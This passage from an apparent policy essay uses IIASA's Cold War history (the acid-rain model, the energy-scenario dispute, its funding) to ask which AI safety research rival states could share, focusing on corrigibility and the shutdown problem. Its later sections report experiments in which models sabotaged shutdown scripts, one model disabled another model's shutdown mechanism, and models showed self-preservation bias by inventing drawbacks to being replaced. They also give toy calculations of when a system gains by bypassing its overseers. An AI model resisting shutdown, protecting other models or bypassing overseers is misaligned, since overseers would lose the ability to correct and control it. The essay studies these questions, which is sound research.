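These methods were called systems analysis, the use of mathematical models to study problems with many connected parts. The term's vagueness was useful. In a 1992 talk published by IIASA, its first director, Howard Raiffa, recalled the argument that nobody would know what the name meant, which would give the institute a clean slate.

The founders also designed the institute so that neither side could control it. The two superpowers would each pay a third of the planned $3 million budget. The director would be American and the chairman of the council Soviet. Under a draft charter from 1971, council decisions needed the votes of three-quarters of the founding members. Seven founders were Western and five were Eastern, so neither bloc could reach the required nine votes alone. The members were scientific academies and similar bodies rather than governments, because West Germany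 did not yet recognise East Germany and would not have signed a treaty with it.

### Subjects that both blocs could accept

The negotiators agreed early to avoid military subjects, but argued for years about how practical the research should be. The Soviet side preferred to work on methods, which were less likely to cause political trouble. The Western side thought the institute would be worthless unless it applied the methods to real problems. The institute ended up both developing methods and applying them.

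Raiffa toured the members' capitals and collected project suggestions. No suggestion had every member's support, so he assembled a programme with something for each. The agenda was therefore partly a trade, in which members tolerated other countries' projects in return for their own. Raiffa favoured long-range problems because he expected governments to interfere less with them. If they interfered anyway, researchers could retreat for a while to the methods group.

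Some subjects were still too contentious. Aurelio Peccei, an Italian industrialist, wanted the institute to build models of the world's future, like those behind the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*. Solly Zuckerman, the British government's chief scientific adviser, opposed this. They agreed that the institute would hold conferences to review other people's global models but not work on one itself. In 1974, Raiffa proposed a summer exercise on subjects such as the economics of mining metal-rich nodules from the deep sea bed. The council refused because governments were negotiating the law of the sea.

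Within these limits, Eastern researchers had more freedom than they had at home. Rindzeviciute's *The power of systems* calls the institute a rare zone of freedom where leading Soviet scientists could try out new ideas. At a conference there in 1983, for example, Soviet scholars began publicly discussing the theories of Nikolai Kondratieff, an economist whose work Stalin had condemned.

### The acid-rain model

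By the mid-1980s the institute no longer avoided diplomacy. Sulphur from power stations can cross several borders before it falls as acid rain, so one country's pollution may destroy a neighbour's forests. Governments from both blocs signed a convention on the problem in 1979. McDonald reports that since 1986 the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe has used IIASA's acid-rain model, RAINS, as the key scientific support for negotiations under the convention.

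RAINS estimated each country's sulphur emissions from its energy use, then how much of the sulphur would fall on each part of Europe. It compared that deposition with what the soils and lakes there could absorb without damage. It also estimated each country's cost of cutting emissions, so negotiators could look for the cheapest way to protect a given area.

An example with invented numbers shows why this was useful. Countries A and B each emit 100 units of sulphur. Half of A's sulphur and a fifth of B's falls on a forest in B, so the forest receives 70 units, but it can absorb only 40. Cutting a unit costs 1 in A and 2 in B. If both countries make the same percentage cut, each has to cut about 43 units, at a total cost of 129. If A alone cuts 60 units, the forest gets the same protection at a cost of 60.

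A 1985 agreement asked every country that joined it for the same 30% cut. The 1994 sulphur protocol instead set different targets for different countries, and negotiators used RAINS to work them out.

Several things probably made the model acceptable to governments that distrusted each other. Researchers from both blocs worked at the institute, and none of their work was confidential. Governments reported their own emissions under the convention, so they could recognise their own figures in the results. They also kept political decisions for themselves. In the example, the model can find the cheapest plan, but A may still ask why it should pay the full cost of saving B's forest. Diplomats can argue about that without disputing where the sulphur falls.

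The Soviet Union no longer existed by 1994, so the protocol is weak evidence of what rivals can do together. The model's use from 1986 is better evidence, because the Cold War was still going on then.

### The energy study

The institute's main project in the 1970s, a study of the world's energy system, went less well. It began after the oil shock of 1973 and involved more than 140 scientists from 20 countries. The final report, *Energy in a Finite World*, appeared in 1981. The team used a set of computer models to produce the report's two detailed scenarios for 1980 to 2030, one with high economic growth and one with low growth. The team said the study would give governments the facts they needed for any energy policy.

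Bill Keepin came to the institute in 1981 to study these models and began to doubt them. *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios* (Keepin, 1983) describes how he took the team's inputs to the models and tried to reproduce the scenarios with a hand calculator.

For electricity, he accepted the study's projection of demand and ranked the sources by their assumed cost.

| Source of electricity | Assumed cost, in 1975 dollars per kilowatt-year |
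|---|---|
| Hydroelectric | 85 |
| Conventional nuclear | 136 |
| Fast breeder nuclear | 143 |
| Coal | 152 to 154 |

The team had also set a limit on how quickly each source could grow. Keepin used as much hydroelectric power as its limit allowed, then as much conventional nuclear power, and continued down the list until he met the demand. In the high scenario for the region that included Western Europe and Japan, his results matched the models' exactly up to 2010 and closely afterwards. The same approach worked for oil, gas and coal. The scenarios were mostly the team's own estimates, which the models had changed little.

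He also found that small changes to the estimates could produce a very different future. Fast breeder reactors, which make more fuel than they use, became a major source of electricity in the scenarios. In the region that included Western Europe and Japan, this happened because the team assumed that the cheapest uranium would run out around 2005. The cost of conventional nuclear power then rose from $136 to $146, which made breeders $3, or about 2%, cheaper. The supply model always used the cheapest source, so it added breeders at the maximum rate allowed. In the low scenario for Latin America, the team had put 1.6% of the region's uranium in the cheap category. Raising this to 8.7% would have removed breeders from the scenario.

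Nobody knew in 1981 how much cheap uranium Latin America had, so choosing 1.6% was a judgement. Other choices involved values more directly. For example, the supply model could limit pollution, but the team did not use those limits for the scenarios. An environmental campaigner and a reactor designer could have run the same software and reached opposite conclusions, and both could have said truthfully that the computer had found the cheapest plan.

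Keepin criticized only the scenarios. He praised the study's data on world energy and noted that many participants disagreed, some very strongly, with how their colleagues had built the scenarios. He referred readers to Brian Wynne for a fuller analysis of the informal judgements behind them. A decade later, *The IIASA scenarios of 1981 compared with the IEW results of 1992* (Schrattenholzer, 1992) still discussed the reverberations of Keepin's and Wynne's articles.

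### The study leaders' reply

Wolf Häfele, who had led the study, and his colleague Rogner replied to Keepin in *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios?* (1984). They argue that Keepin had misunderstood what the models were for. The team had used them to keep a huge amount of data consistent across seven regions, not to predict the future. They add that any problem looks easy once somebody has solved it, and that choosing the inputs had taken years of research.

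This is a reasonable defence of the work that went into the study. But if the conclusions came from the inputs, readers had to judge whether the inputs were right, and they could not do that from the size of the computer models.

Häfele and Rogner also found a weakness in one of Keepin's calculations. He had raised the cost of nuclear power in the United States and Canada by 16% and reported that nuclear power then disappeared by 2030 if the limit on coal mining was also 7% higher. The 7% referred to the total over fifty years, and by 2030 his annual limit was almost 40% higher than the original. Häfele and Rogner ran the supply model with each figure.

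| Calculation for the low scenario | Coal limit in 2030 | Nuclear share of electricity in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Original study | Unchanged | 77% |
| Häfele and Rogner, nuclear costs up 16% | 7% higher | 25% |
| Häfele and Rogner, nuclear costs up 16% | About 40% higher | 3% |
| Keepin, nuclear costs up 16% | About 40% higher | 0% |

Keepin was therefore wrong that nuclear power would disappear, and his description of the coal limit was misleading. However, the second row supports his main point. Even with the smaller change to coal, a 16% rise in costs removed two-thirds of the nuclear power from the scenario.

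Häfele and Rogner thought the real disagreement was about how people should live. Some of the study's critics wanted a "soft" path, with small local energy sources and lower consumption. Häfele and Rogner refused to tell people who used 0.2 kilowatts each that they could never expect more than 0.6, when North Americans used 10. They considered a world average of 3 to 4 kilowatts reasonable. For eight billion people, this comes to 24 to 32 billion kilowatts, compared with 16 billion at an average of 2. Both positions are morally serious, but the choice between them largely determined, before anyone ran a model, how many power stations the world would need.

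This dispute did not obviously divide East from West. The institute had carefully balanced capitalist and communist members, but that did not protect it against an assumption that planners in both blocs might share.

### How American funding ended

American support for the institute was already collapsing before Keepin published his criticism. In 1981, Ronald Reagan's administration proposed halving the budget of the office that paid the American contribution, and the office dropped IIASA, citing other priorities, a lack of Soviet reciprocity and poor research. Congress restored the money for 1982. The administration then removed it from the next budget, this time also citing national security. A British magazine had accused a Soviet official at the institute of spying on North Sea oil exploration. He denied the accusation but resigned.

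Reagan's science adviser confirmed the withdrawal in March 1982. He repeated the concerns about reciprocity and Soviet abuse of the institute, and added that paying would be inappropriate while the United States was protesting martial law in Poland. Research on forests and water was unrelated to Poland, but its funding still depended on relations between the American and Soviet governments.

The United States remained a member because its membership belonged to a scientific academy rather than the government. The National Academy of Sciences left at the end of 1982, and its replacement, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, raised $1.15 million for 1983. This was 57% of its dues, and the other members accepted the shortfall. The Soviet government also decided to leave, but it changed its mind after Jermen Gvishiani, who had negotiated the institute's creation, organised a campaign to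 stay. Britain's membership ended because the organisation that offered to take over from the Royal Society could not find the money.

From 1984, the American government was willing to pay for individual projects, but each proposal took more than a year to review. McDonald writes that other members were envious because they also wanted to pay less and choose their favourite projects.

Broader American support returned in 1990, after a dispute about climate change. At a conference in 1989, most countries had wanted targets for cutting greenhouse gases, while the United States argued that nobody knew enough about how to make the cuts or what they would cost. President George H. W. Bush asked for something that could provide this knowledge, and his officials considered IIASA. They wanted it to study global environmental change and economic reform in formerly communist countries. In 1991 the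 institute adopted a plan centred on environmental, economic and technological change, which also suited other members.

### Lessons for a joint AI project

The institute's history partly supports the concentration hypothesis. Its members disagreed about how to run a society, and they spent their shared money on energy, food and pollution. The 1989 dispute increased the money for shared research. But the founders chose the research subjects before they had a budget, so there is no earlier agenda to compare them with. Bargaining also partly shaped Raiffa's programme.

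Members of a joint AI project could agree to fund research on catastrophic misuse and still disagree about the estimates it relies on. Suppose they will release a model only if it adds less than 0.01 to the expected number of successful biological attacks. Tests show that it raises an attacker's chance of success by 2 in 100,000. If 1,000 people would try, the model adds 0.02 and the members withhold it. If 400 would try, it adds 0.008 and they release it. Nobody can measure how many people would try, so a government in a hurry could argue for 400 and a cautious one for 1,000. Their disagreement would not appear in the budget, because both would have paid for catastrophe testing.

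Publishing the inputs would help. Keepin could redo the energy study's calculations because the team had documented its models in detail, and Häfele and Rogner could find his mistake because he had documented his work too. But biological tests would have to stay partly secret.

Money would be a bigger problem for a joint AI project than it was for IIASA. Foundations and companies were able to keep the United States in the institute for about a million dollars a year, but they could hardly cover a government's share of the cost of a frontier training run. If the project paid for its safety research from a separate and much smaller fund, donors might be able to cover a government's share of that fund.

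## Corrigibility as research that rival states could share

IIASA's members found it easier to study energy and pollution together than military subjects. Corrigibility is the obvious counterpart in a joint AI project, since a model can accept shutdown however it answers questions about the islets. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) describes corrigibility as an "agnostic" and "amoral" target, since developers can aim for it without first writing down all of human morality. How agnostic it is in practice depends on the method researchers use and on who can give the system orders.

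### The shutdown problem

A system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) lists what a solution would require. The system should shut down when someone presses its shutdown button, and it should not prevent or cause the press. Any new systems it builds should obey the button too. Until someone presses the button, the system should pursue its normal goal.

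The simplest approach is to reward the system for shutting down, but the reward has to be the right size. Suppose a system's expected score is 10 points if it keeps running, its programmers will press the button half the time, and disabling the button takes 1 point off its score. If shutting down earns 2 points, the system averages 6 by leaving the button alone and 9 by disabling it, so it disables it. If shutting down earns 20 points, the system does best by pressing its own button, or by behaving so badly that the programmers press it. A reward of 10 removes both incentives, but only while the expected score for running stays at 10.

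Soares and colleagues examine a technique called utility indifference, which adjusts the reward automatically. One of them, Stuart Armstrong, had proposed it. Let $U_N$ be the system's score for its normal goal and $U_S$ a score that rewards a proper shutdown. If nobody presses the button, the system receives $U_N$. If somebody does, it receives $U_S$ plus a correction:

$$f(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press}, a] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press}, a]$$

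Here $a$ is the action the system takes before it finds out about the button. If it expects 10 from running and 2 from shutting down, the correction is 8. If it instead expects 50 from running, the correction rises to 48. The system expects the same total whether or not the button is pressed, so it gains nothing by spending resources to influence the button. The formula works whatever $U_N$ rewards, so Korean and Japanese ministries could use it with opposite goals.

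Unfortunately, the correction also cancels the penalty for building things that nobody can stop. Suppose the system is writing software for construction machinery, and making the machinery respond to the shutdown button would lower the system's normal score from 10 to 9.9. If the system skips this work, the machinery will keep running after the button is pressed, which $U_S$ scores at −100. The correction then becomes 110 and brings the total back to 10. Since this is higher than 9.9, the system builds machinery that doesn't respond to the button.

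The system also plans as though nobody will ever press the button, which leads to strange behaviour. In an example from the paper, it earns 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the coin is worth 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the system values this plan at 10 and builds the arm.

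Even defining "shut down" is difficult. If a system is halfway through constructing a building, stopping its machines immediately might endanger people, but dismantling the building safely would require it to keep running for days. Soares and colleagues concluded that nobody had a solution. None of these difficulties involves politics, so Korean and Japanese researchers could work on all of them without mentioning the islets.

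### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a different reason for a system to accept shutdown. The system tries to serve a person but is unsure what she wants. If she switches it off, that is evidence that it was about to do something she would dislike.

The system can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action to a person and let her decide. Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If she always judges correctly, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6.

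If she judges wrongly with probability $e$, she sometimes stops a good action or allows a bad one. Deferring is then worth

$$0.6(1-e)\times 10 - 0.4e\times 10 = 6 - 10e$$

This falls below 2 once $e$ exceeds 0.4, and the system then does better by bypassing her. When the possible gain and loss are the same size, a system that leans towards acting should defer only if the overseer is less likely to be wrong than it is, so the more confident the system is, the more reliable the overseer must be.

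| System's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect overseer | Error rate above which it stops deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |

A system that is completely certain has nothing to learn from its overseer. According to *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), deferring is then never the best choice if the overseer can make mistakes. Sometimes a system is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But designers can't keep every system deferential by making it permanently unsure, because a very unsure system isn't much use.

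### Overseers who disagree

The off-switch game has one human player, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave the case of a second human to future work. A joint project would have several overseers. If the system is trying to serve all the members, an overseer with unusual values would look to the system like one who makes mistakes.

Suppose a Japanese official controls the switch and misjudges 10% of actions by his own standards. Deferring to him is worth 5 to the system, while acting without him is worth 2. Now suppose that in another 35% of cases he judges correctly for Japan but contradicts the values that the members agreed on. The system treats these cases as errors too, so it puts his error rate at 45%, even though he is no more careless than before. Deferring is then worth only 1.5, which gives the system a reason to bypass him.

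Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that an overseer makes fewer mistakes as the stakes rise. With one setting of their formula, the overseer wrongly stops an action worth 1 point in 45% of cases, but an action worth 10 points in only 12%. This assumption is reasonable for careless mistakes but describes value disputes poorly, because governments often disagree most about what they care about most. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the game to any pattern of human error, so researchers could model overseers whose disagreements grow with the stakes.

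A better system might learn that the official is reliable about viruses and partisan about the islets. If it puts his error rate at 5% on viruses and 50% on the islets, deferring to him is worth 5.5 on viruses and 1 on the islets. It would accept his correction about viruses but resist it about the islets, and the Japanese government would be unlikely to fund an off switch that worked only when South Korea agreed.

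Designers could avoid this by building the system to serve whoever holds the switch, but then only that person's values would count, and the member states would argue about who should hold it. Research on deference through value uncertainty is therefore less neutral about values than research on the switch itself, because someone has to decide whose values the system is uncertain about.

### When the system misunderstands what people want

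Carey (2017) objects in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that a system's uncertainty about human values may fail to make it accept shutdown just when people need the off switch. People switch a system off because something has gone wrong, and the fault may be in the part that interprets their wishes. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, formalizes the assistance games described earlier.)

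In Carey's example, a risky action is equally likely to gain the person 2 points or lose her 50, and a safe action gains her 1. One system in ten has a plus sign where there should be a minus, so it scores a loss of 50 as a gain of 54. The faulty system takes the risky action whatever she tells it and ignores her instruction to shut down. In 5% of cases, the system is faulty and the action is harmful. Averaged over all cases, these losses come to 2.5 points, more than she can gain from the rest.

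Soares and colleagues had described a similar failure. A system whose goal is to maximise people's inner satisfaction might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, and willing to learn, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

Carey then hard-codes the system to obey the shutdown instruction. The person asks for the safe action, which nine systems in ten take, and she shuts down the faulty one, so she earns 0.9 points on average. But the losses return if the faulty system can find a way to avoid the situation in which the switch works.

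Carey wants systems that follow shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, for instance that developers have implemented one small, verified module correctly. This would suit rivals because Japanese and Korean engineers, for example, could inspect such a module together, but they might never agree that a system had understood what both countries want.

### Making correction the goal

*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) builds on Max Harms's proposal to make corrigibility, or accepting correction, a system's only goal. The paper suggests training a system by rewarding it for deferring to simulated overseers, or by using a constitution that contains only principles about corrigibility. Such a system wouldn't need to work out whether the Japanese official was right about the islets before it stopped, so disagreement among the members would not weaken the off switch. It would still need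 to know whether he was an authorised overseer.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* takes a more formal approach, keeping several safety goals separate from the task reward and giving them priority over it. The paper claims that this design satisfies the 2015 conditions even when the system has incomplete information and can copy itself. It also proves that a system can be corrigible without being net beneficial, and vice versa. The design guarantees both only if the overseers are at least mildly vigilant.

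In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) designs a safety layer that developers could add to a system with almost any goal, so that the system doesn't resist changes by "authorized parties". The proofs are limited to a large set of "non-hostile universes" because a strong enough attacker might break the layer, and in a project among rival states that attacker might be a member.

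The philosopher Elliott Thornley developed another method, which trains a system to have no preference between short and long runs, so that it gains nothing by prolonging its own run. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes an experiment in which Cullen and colleagues trained agents this way in a simple game. The agents learned to choose the length of a run almost at random and to collect as many coins as they could in the time they had.

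Thorstad objects that this reduces performance too much. If a short run earns 1 coin and a long one earns 99, an ordinary agent takes the long run, while a neutral agent averages 50 coins. He calls such losses a safety tax. Members of a joint project could agree completely about the islets and still disagree about how high a tax to accept, especially if some of them were counting on income from the model.

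He also doubts that the shutdown problem is as hard as others believe. A system that cares about people's preferences should treat an emphatic warning of catastrophe as a reason to stop, even if it would otherwise prefer to continue. If he is right, the project could spend less on corrigibility. But he assumes that training gives the system some concern for people and enough sense to recognise a serious warning, and Carey's faulty system shows how that assumption could fail.

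### Whoever holds the authority

The main objection to calling this research value-agnostic is that a corrigible system serves whoever is in charge. Suppose a project trains a model to be honest with the public, and a new minister orders the developers to retrain it to deny a massacre. A corrigible model accepts the retraining, while one that put honesty first might resist it.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a way to construct goals that accept updates. Its impact statement warns that someone could replace a socially beneficial goal with one that serves "limited private interests".

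*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) compares an incorrigible AI to an employee crafty enough to prevent her employer from firing her. A company would have good reason to fear such an employee, but the power to fire also lets a corrupt employer get rid of an accountant who won't falsify the books.

An ideological enforcer could therefore want corrigibility research as much as steerability research, and growth in the corrigibility budget might support the skew hypothesis instead of the concentration hypothesis. This objection is stronger for future systems than for current ones. A ministry that holds a model's weights can usually retrain the model now. The ministry would need corrigibility research only if models became able to resist retraining, and by then every other member would need it too.

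One reply is that corrigibility requires more than obedience. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate authority, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction, including malicious ones. The paper says nobody yet knows how to design an agent that both accepts legitimate correction and keeps ethical limits. Rival states would also disagree about what makes authority legitimate, since the law may support the minister in the example.

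Under Soares and colleagues' definition, a corrigible system also must not deceive or manipulate its programmers. Corrigibility research therefore includes some work on honesty towards overseers, but not towards the public.

Definitions of corrigibility usually include both an official's power to stop a system and the power to change its goals. The power to change goals is much more useful to a censor, because a stopped model can't produce propaganda. Stopping a system still has some use for censorship, since a government might switch off a public service before an election. A joint project could fund work on stopping first and leave goal changes until its members had agreed who could make them.

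The best argument for rival states to fund corrigibility is that correctable mistakes are better than permanent ones. If the project trains its model on a constitution that favours one member, a later majority can correct a corrigible model. A model that resists correction might keep the bias even after every government regretted it. But this argument depends on authority sometimes changing hands. A ruling party could use an obedient system to watch its opponents and stay in power indefinitely, so those who wanted to correct the system would never get the chance.

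### Sharing the off switch

Members could also divide the authority. *Corrigibility Transformation* recommends deciding which channels can be used to update a goal, who may use them, and which updates they may make. It suggests enforcing those decisions through voluntary commitments, regulation or oversight bodies. A joint project might let any member stop the model but require a two-thirds vote to change its goals, the same majority that Forethought's draft requires to change the constitution.

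The best rule for stopping depends on the stakes. In this example, the action again has a 60% chance of being good, and three officials each misjudge 20% of actions, independently of one another. A good action is worth +10. The last two columns show the value of deferring when a bad action is worth −10 and when it is worth −100.

| Who can stop the action | Good actions allowed | Bad actions allowed | Value, bad costs 10 | Value, bad costs 100 |
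|---|---|---|---|---|
| One official alone | 80% | 20% | 4.0 | −3.2 |
| A majority of three | 90% | 10% | 5.0 | 1.2 |
| Any one of three | 51% | 0.8% | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Majority rule works best when mistakes do little harm. When a bad action has a payoff of -100, letting any single official stop an action works better, even though the officials then block about half of the good ones. Under every rule, the system does better by deferring than by acting on its own, so shared authority need not give it a reason to bypass the officials.

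Value disputes would make these figures unreliable, because officials who share an ideology tend to be wrong about the same things. If two of the three always agree, a majority vote is no more reliable than one official's judgment. A member could also bargain with its power to stop the model, much as it could with a vote on new releases.

A voting rule also needs technical safeguards, because whoever controls the machines could ignore a vote. Research on systems that check for approval from several governments before accepting a new goal would protect the smaller members. A government hoping to control the project alone would be unlikely to support this research, though.

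### What the shutdown experiments found

Researchers have tested whether models resist shutdown, and so far the results are better evidence of how models handle conflicting instructions than of any wish to survive.

Thorstad describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would trigger a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, the three most capable models in the test, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

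The researchers then added an instruction to comply with shutdown. Resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When they told Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over any other instruction, it still resisted in 2% of runs. All three models are more than a year old.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, ran a similar test at Google DeepMind. They repeated each version 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro and counted the model as compliant only if it immediately took the step that triggered shutdown.

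| What the model was facing | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Shutdown notice in the middle of the task | 7% |
| The same, with an earlier instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| The same, with shutdown taking priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, with a newer model about to replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown notice after it had finished the task | 100% |

The 93% of runs counted as non-compliant in the first figure include those in which the model tried to hand in its answers early, not only those in which it sabotaged the script. Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the model was trying to finish its work and didn't know which instruction took priority. In a third of the non-compliant runs in the first version, the model considered in its written reasoning whether the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle. One of the researchers compared the setting to an escape room, where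 a voice warning you not to take the key might be part of the game.

One commenter on the post thought the instructions were clear enough. If you let a student take a quiz but tell her to hand over her pen when asked, you don't expect her to hide it. Another argued that the model had still found a reason to avoid shutdown and had merely given more weight to a firm order. He doubted that developers could write a firm order against every harmful shortcut a model might discover. Someone replied that he had good general reasons to expect such behaviour, but that this experiment added little evidence for it.

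The disagreement affects what a joint project should fund. If resistance comes from unclear instructions, the project can reduce it cheaply by writing clearer ones. If models learn to avoid shutdown because it helps with most tasks, the project needs the kind of research that Soares and colleagues began. Thorstad favours the first explanation for these results. He adds that no model in the experiment could have caused serious harm, and that one study of one task can't support a broad conclusion.

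*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini et al., 2026) tested 23 models for this bias without asking them about shutdown directly. Each model read 1,000 scenarios in which a slightly better system might replace an existing one, and judged every scenario twice, once as the existing system and once as the replacement. The paper counted a pair of answers as self-preservation if the model recommended keeping the old system in the first role but installing the new one in the second.

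The rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4, and 13 of the 23 models exceeded 40%. A model that chose at random in both roles would score 25%. The bias was strongest when the new system was less than 2% better. In those cases, biased models tended to invent drawbacks to switching in the first role and dismiss them in the second. More reasoning reduced the bias. For example, one small OpenAI model's rate fell from 70% on its lowest reasoning setting to 38% on its highest.

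The test can't show that a model was protecting itself, because the model might have been playing the role the prompt gave it. The same caution applies to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), which adjusts a very small model's internal activity to make it choose "stop" more often. The paper notes that choosing "keep" doesn't demonstrate a motive to survive. Because this corrigibility research uses a steering method, a joint project could record it under either corrigibility or steering.

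Models may also protect each other. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes an experiment by researchers in Berkeley and Santa Cruz. In 99.7% of trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of another model with which it had a history of good interactions. Unclear priorities are a less convincing explanation here, because one of the researchers told Fortune that the prompts did not stress completing a task. If other models behave this way, a joint project couldn't safely rely on one member's model to watch another's.

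In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". The phrase describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control. None of the studies gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour in real use. The review covers models released up to mid-2025, so it can't establish how newer ones behave.

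Rivals could run all these experiments together without discussing their political differences. They might still argue about the prompts, since small changes in wording raised Gemini's compliance from 7% to 100%. A government that wanted an early release would prefer to test with the clearest instructions, while a cautious one would want to include the confusing instructions that real users write.

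### What counts as a catastrophe

Catastrophe prevention is the other main candidate for value-agnostic research. Governments already agree on some of it. For example, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists loss of control among four systemic risks that developers must assess. Members of a joint project's board would probably also agree on preventing pandemics.

But definitions of catastrophe can contain value judgements. Thorstad quotes a standard definition of existential catastrophe, which includes the extinction of intelligent life from Earth and the permanent destruction of its potential for "desirable future development". Every government opposes extinction, but a communist official and a liberal one would disagree about which future is desirable, and each might see the permanent worldwide victory of the other's system as a catastrophe.

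Whether control has been lost depends on whose control is meant. Uuk and colleagues define loss of control from the developer's point of view, as a situation in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. If an American contractor secretly trained the joint model to favour Washington, the contractor could still steer it, so nobody would have lost control by this definition, though the German government would disagree.

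"Social stability" would be harder to settle. China's content standard lists damage to social stability in the same group of risks as terrorism, and a Chinese member could argue that a joint project should treat it as a catastrophe too. Civil wars have killed millions of people. If helping protesters organise added a 1 in 10,000 chance of a war that would kill a million people, the expected toll would be 100 deaths, the same as for a model that added a 1 in a million chance of a pandemic that would kill 100 million.

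Other members could reply that the first estimate is a guess and that protests often prevent worse violence. They could also say that people have a right to organise, but that would raise the value dispute that catastrophe research was supposed to avoid. If the Chinese member won the argument, the project would fund classifiers that detect requests for help with protests and record the spending as catastrophe prevention.

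Members might try to exclude such cases by counting only harms that are both severe and hard to reverse. Uuk and colleagues describe a classification by Stix and colleagues that sorts losses of control this way. This rule would exclude most protests, but a government would consider its own overthrow both severe and irreversible.

Members would have less to argue about in a list of mechanisms than in a list of outcomes. The project could fund tests of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, break into a power grid or copy itself to other computers. They could check whether a test concerned pathogens without agreeing on what makes a society stable.

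Persuasion would still be difficult for rival states to study together. Uuk and colleagues rightly include it among eight properties relevant to loss of control, because a system that can talk its overseers out of shutting it down isn't really under their control. But a test of how well a model changes people's political opinions would also interest a propaganda ministry, and the members would have to choose which opinions the model should try to change.
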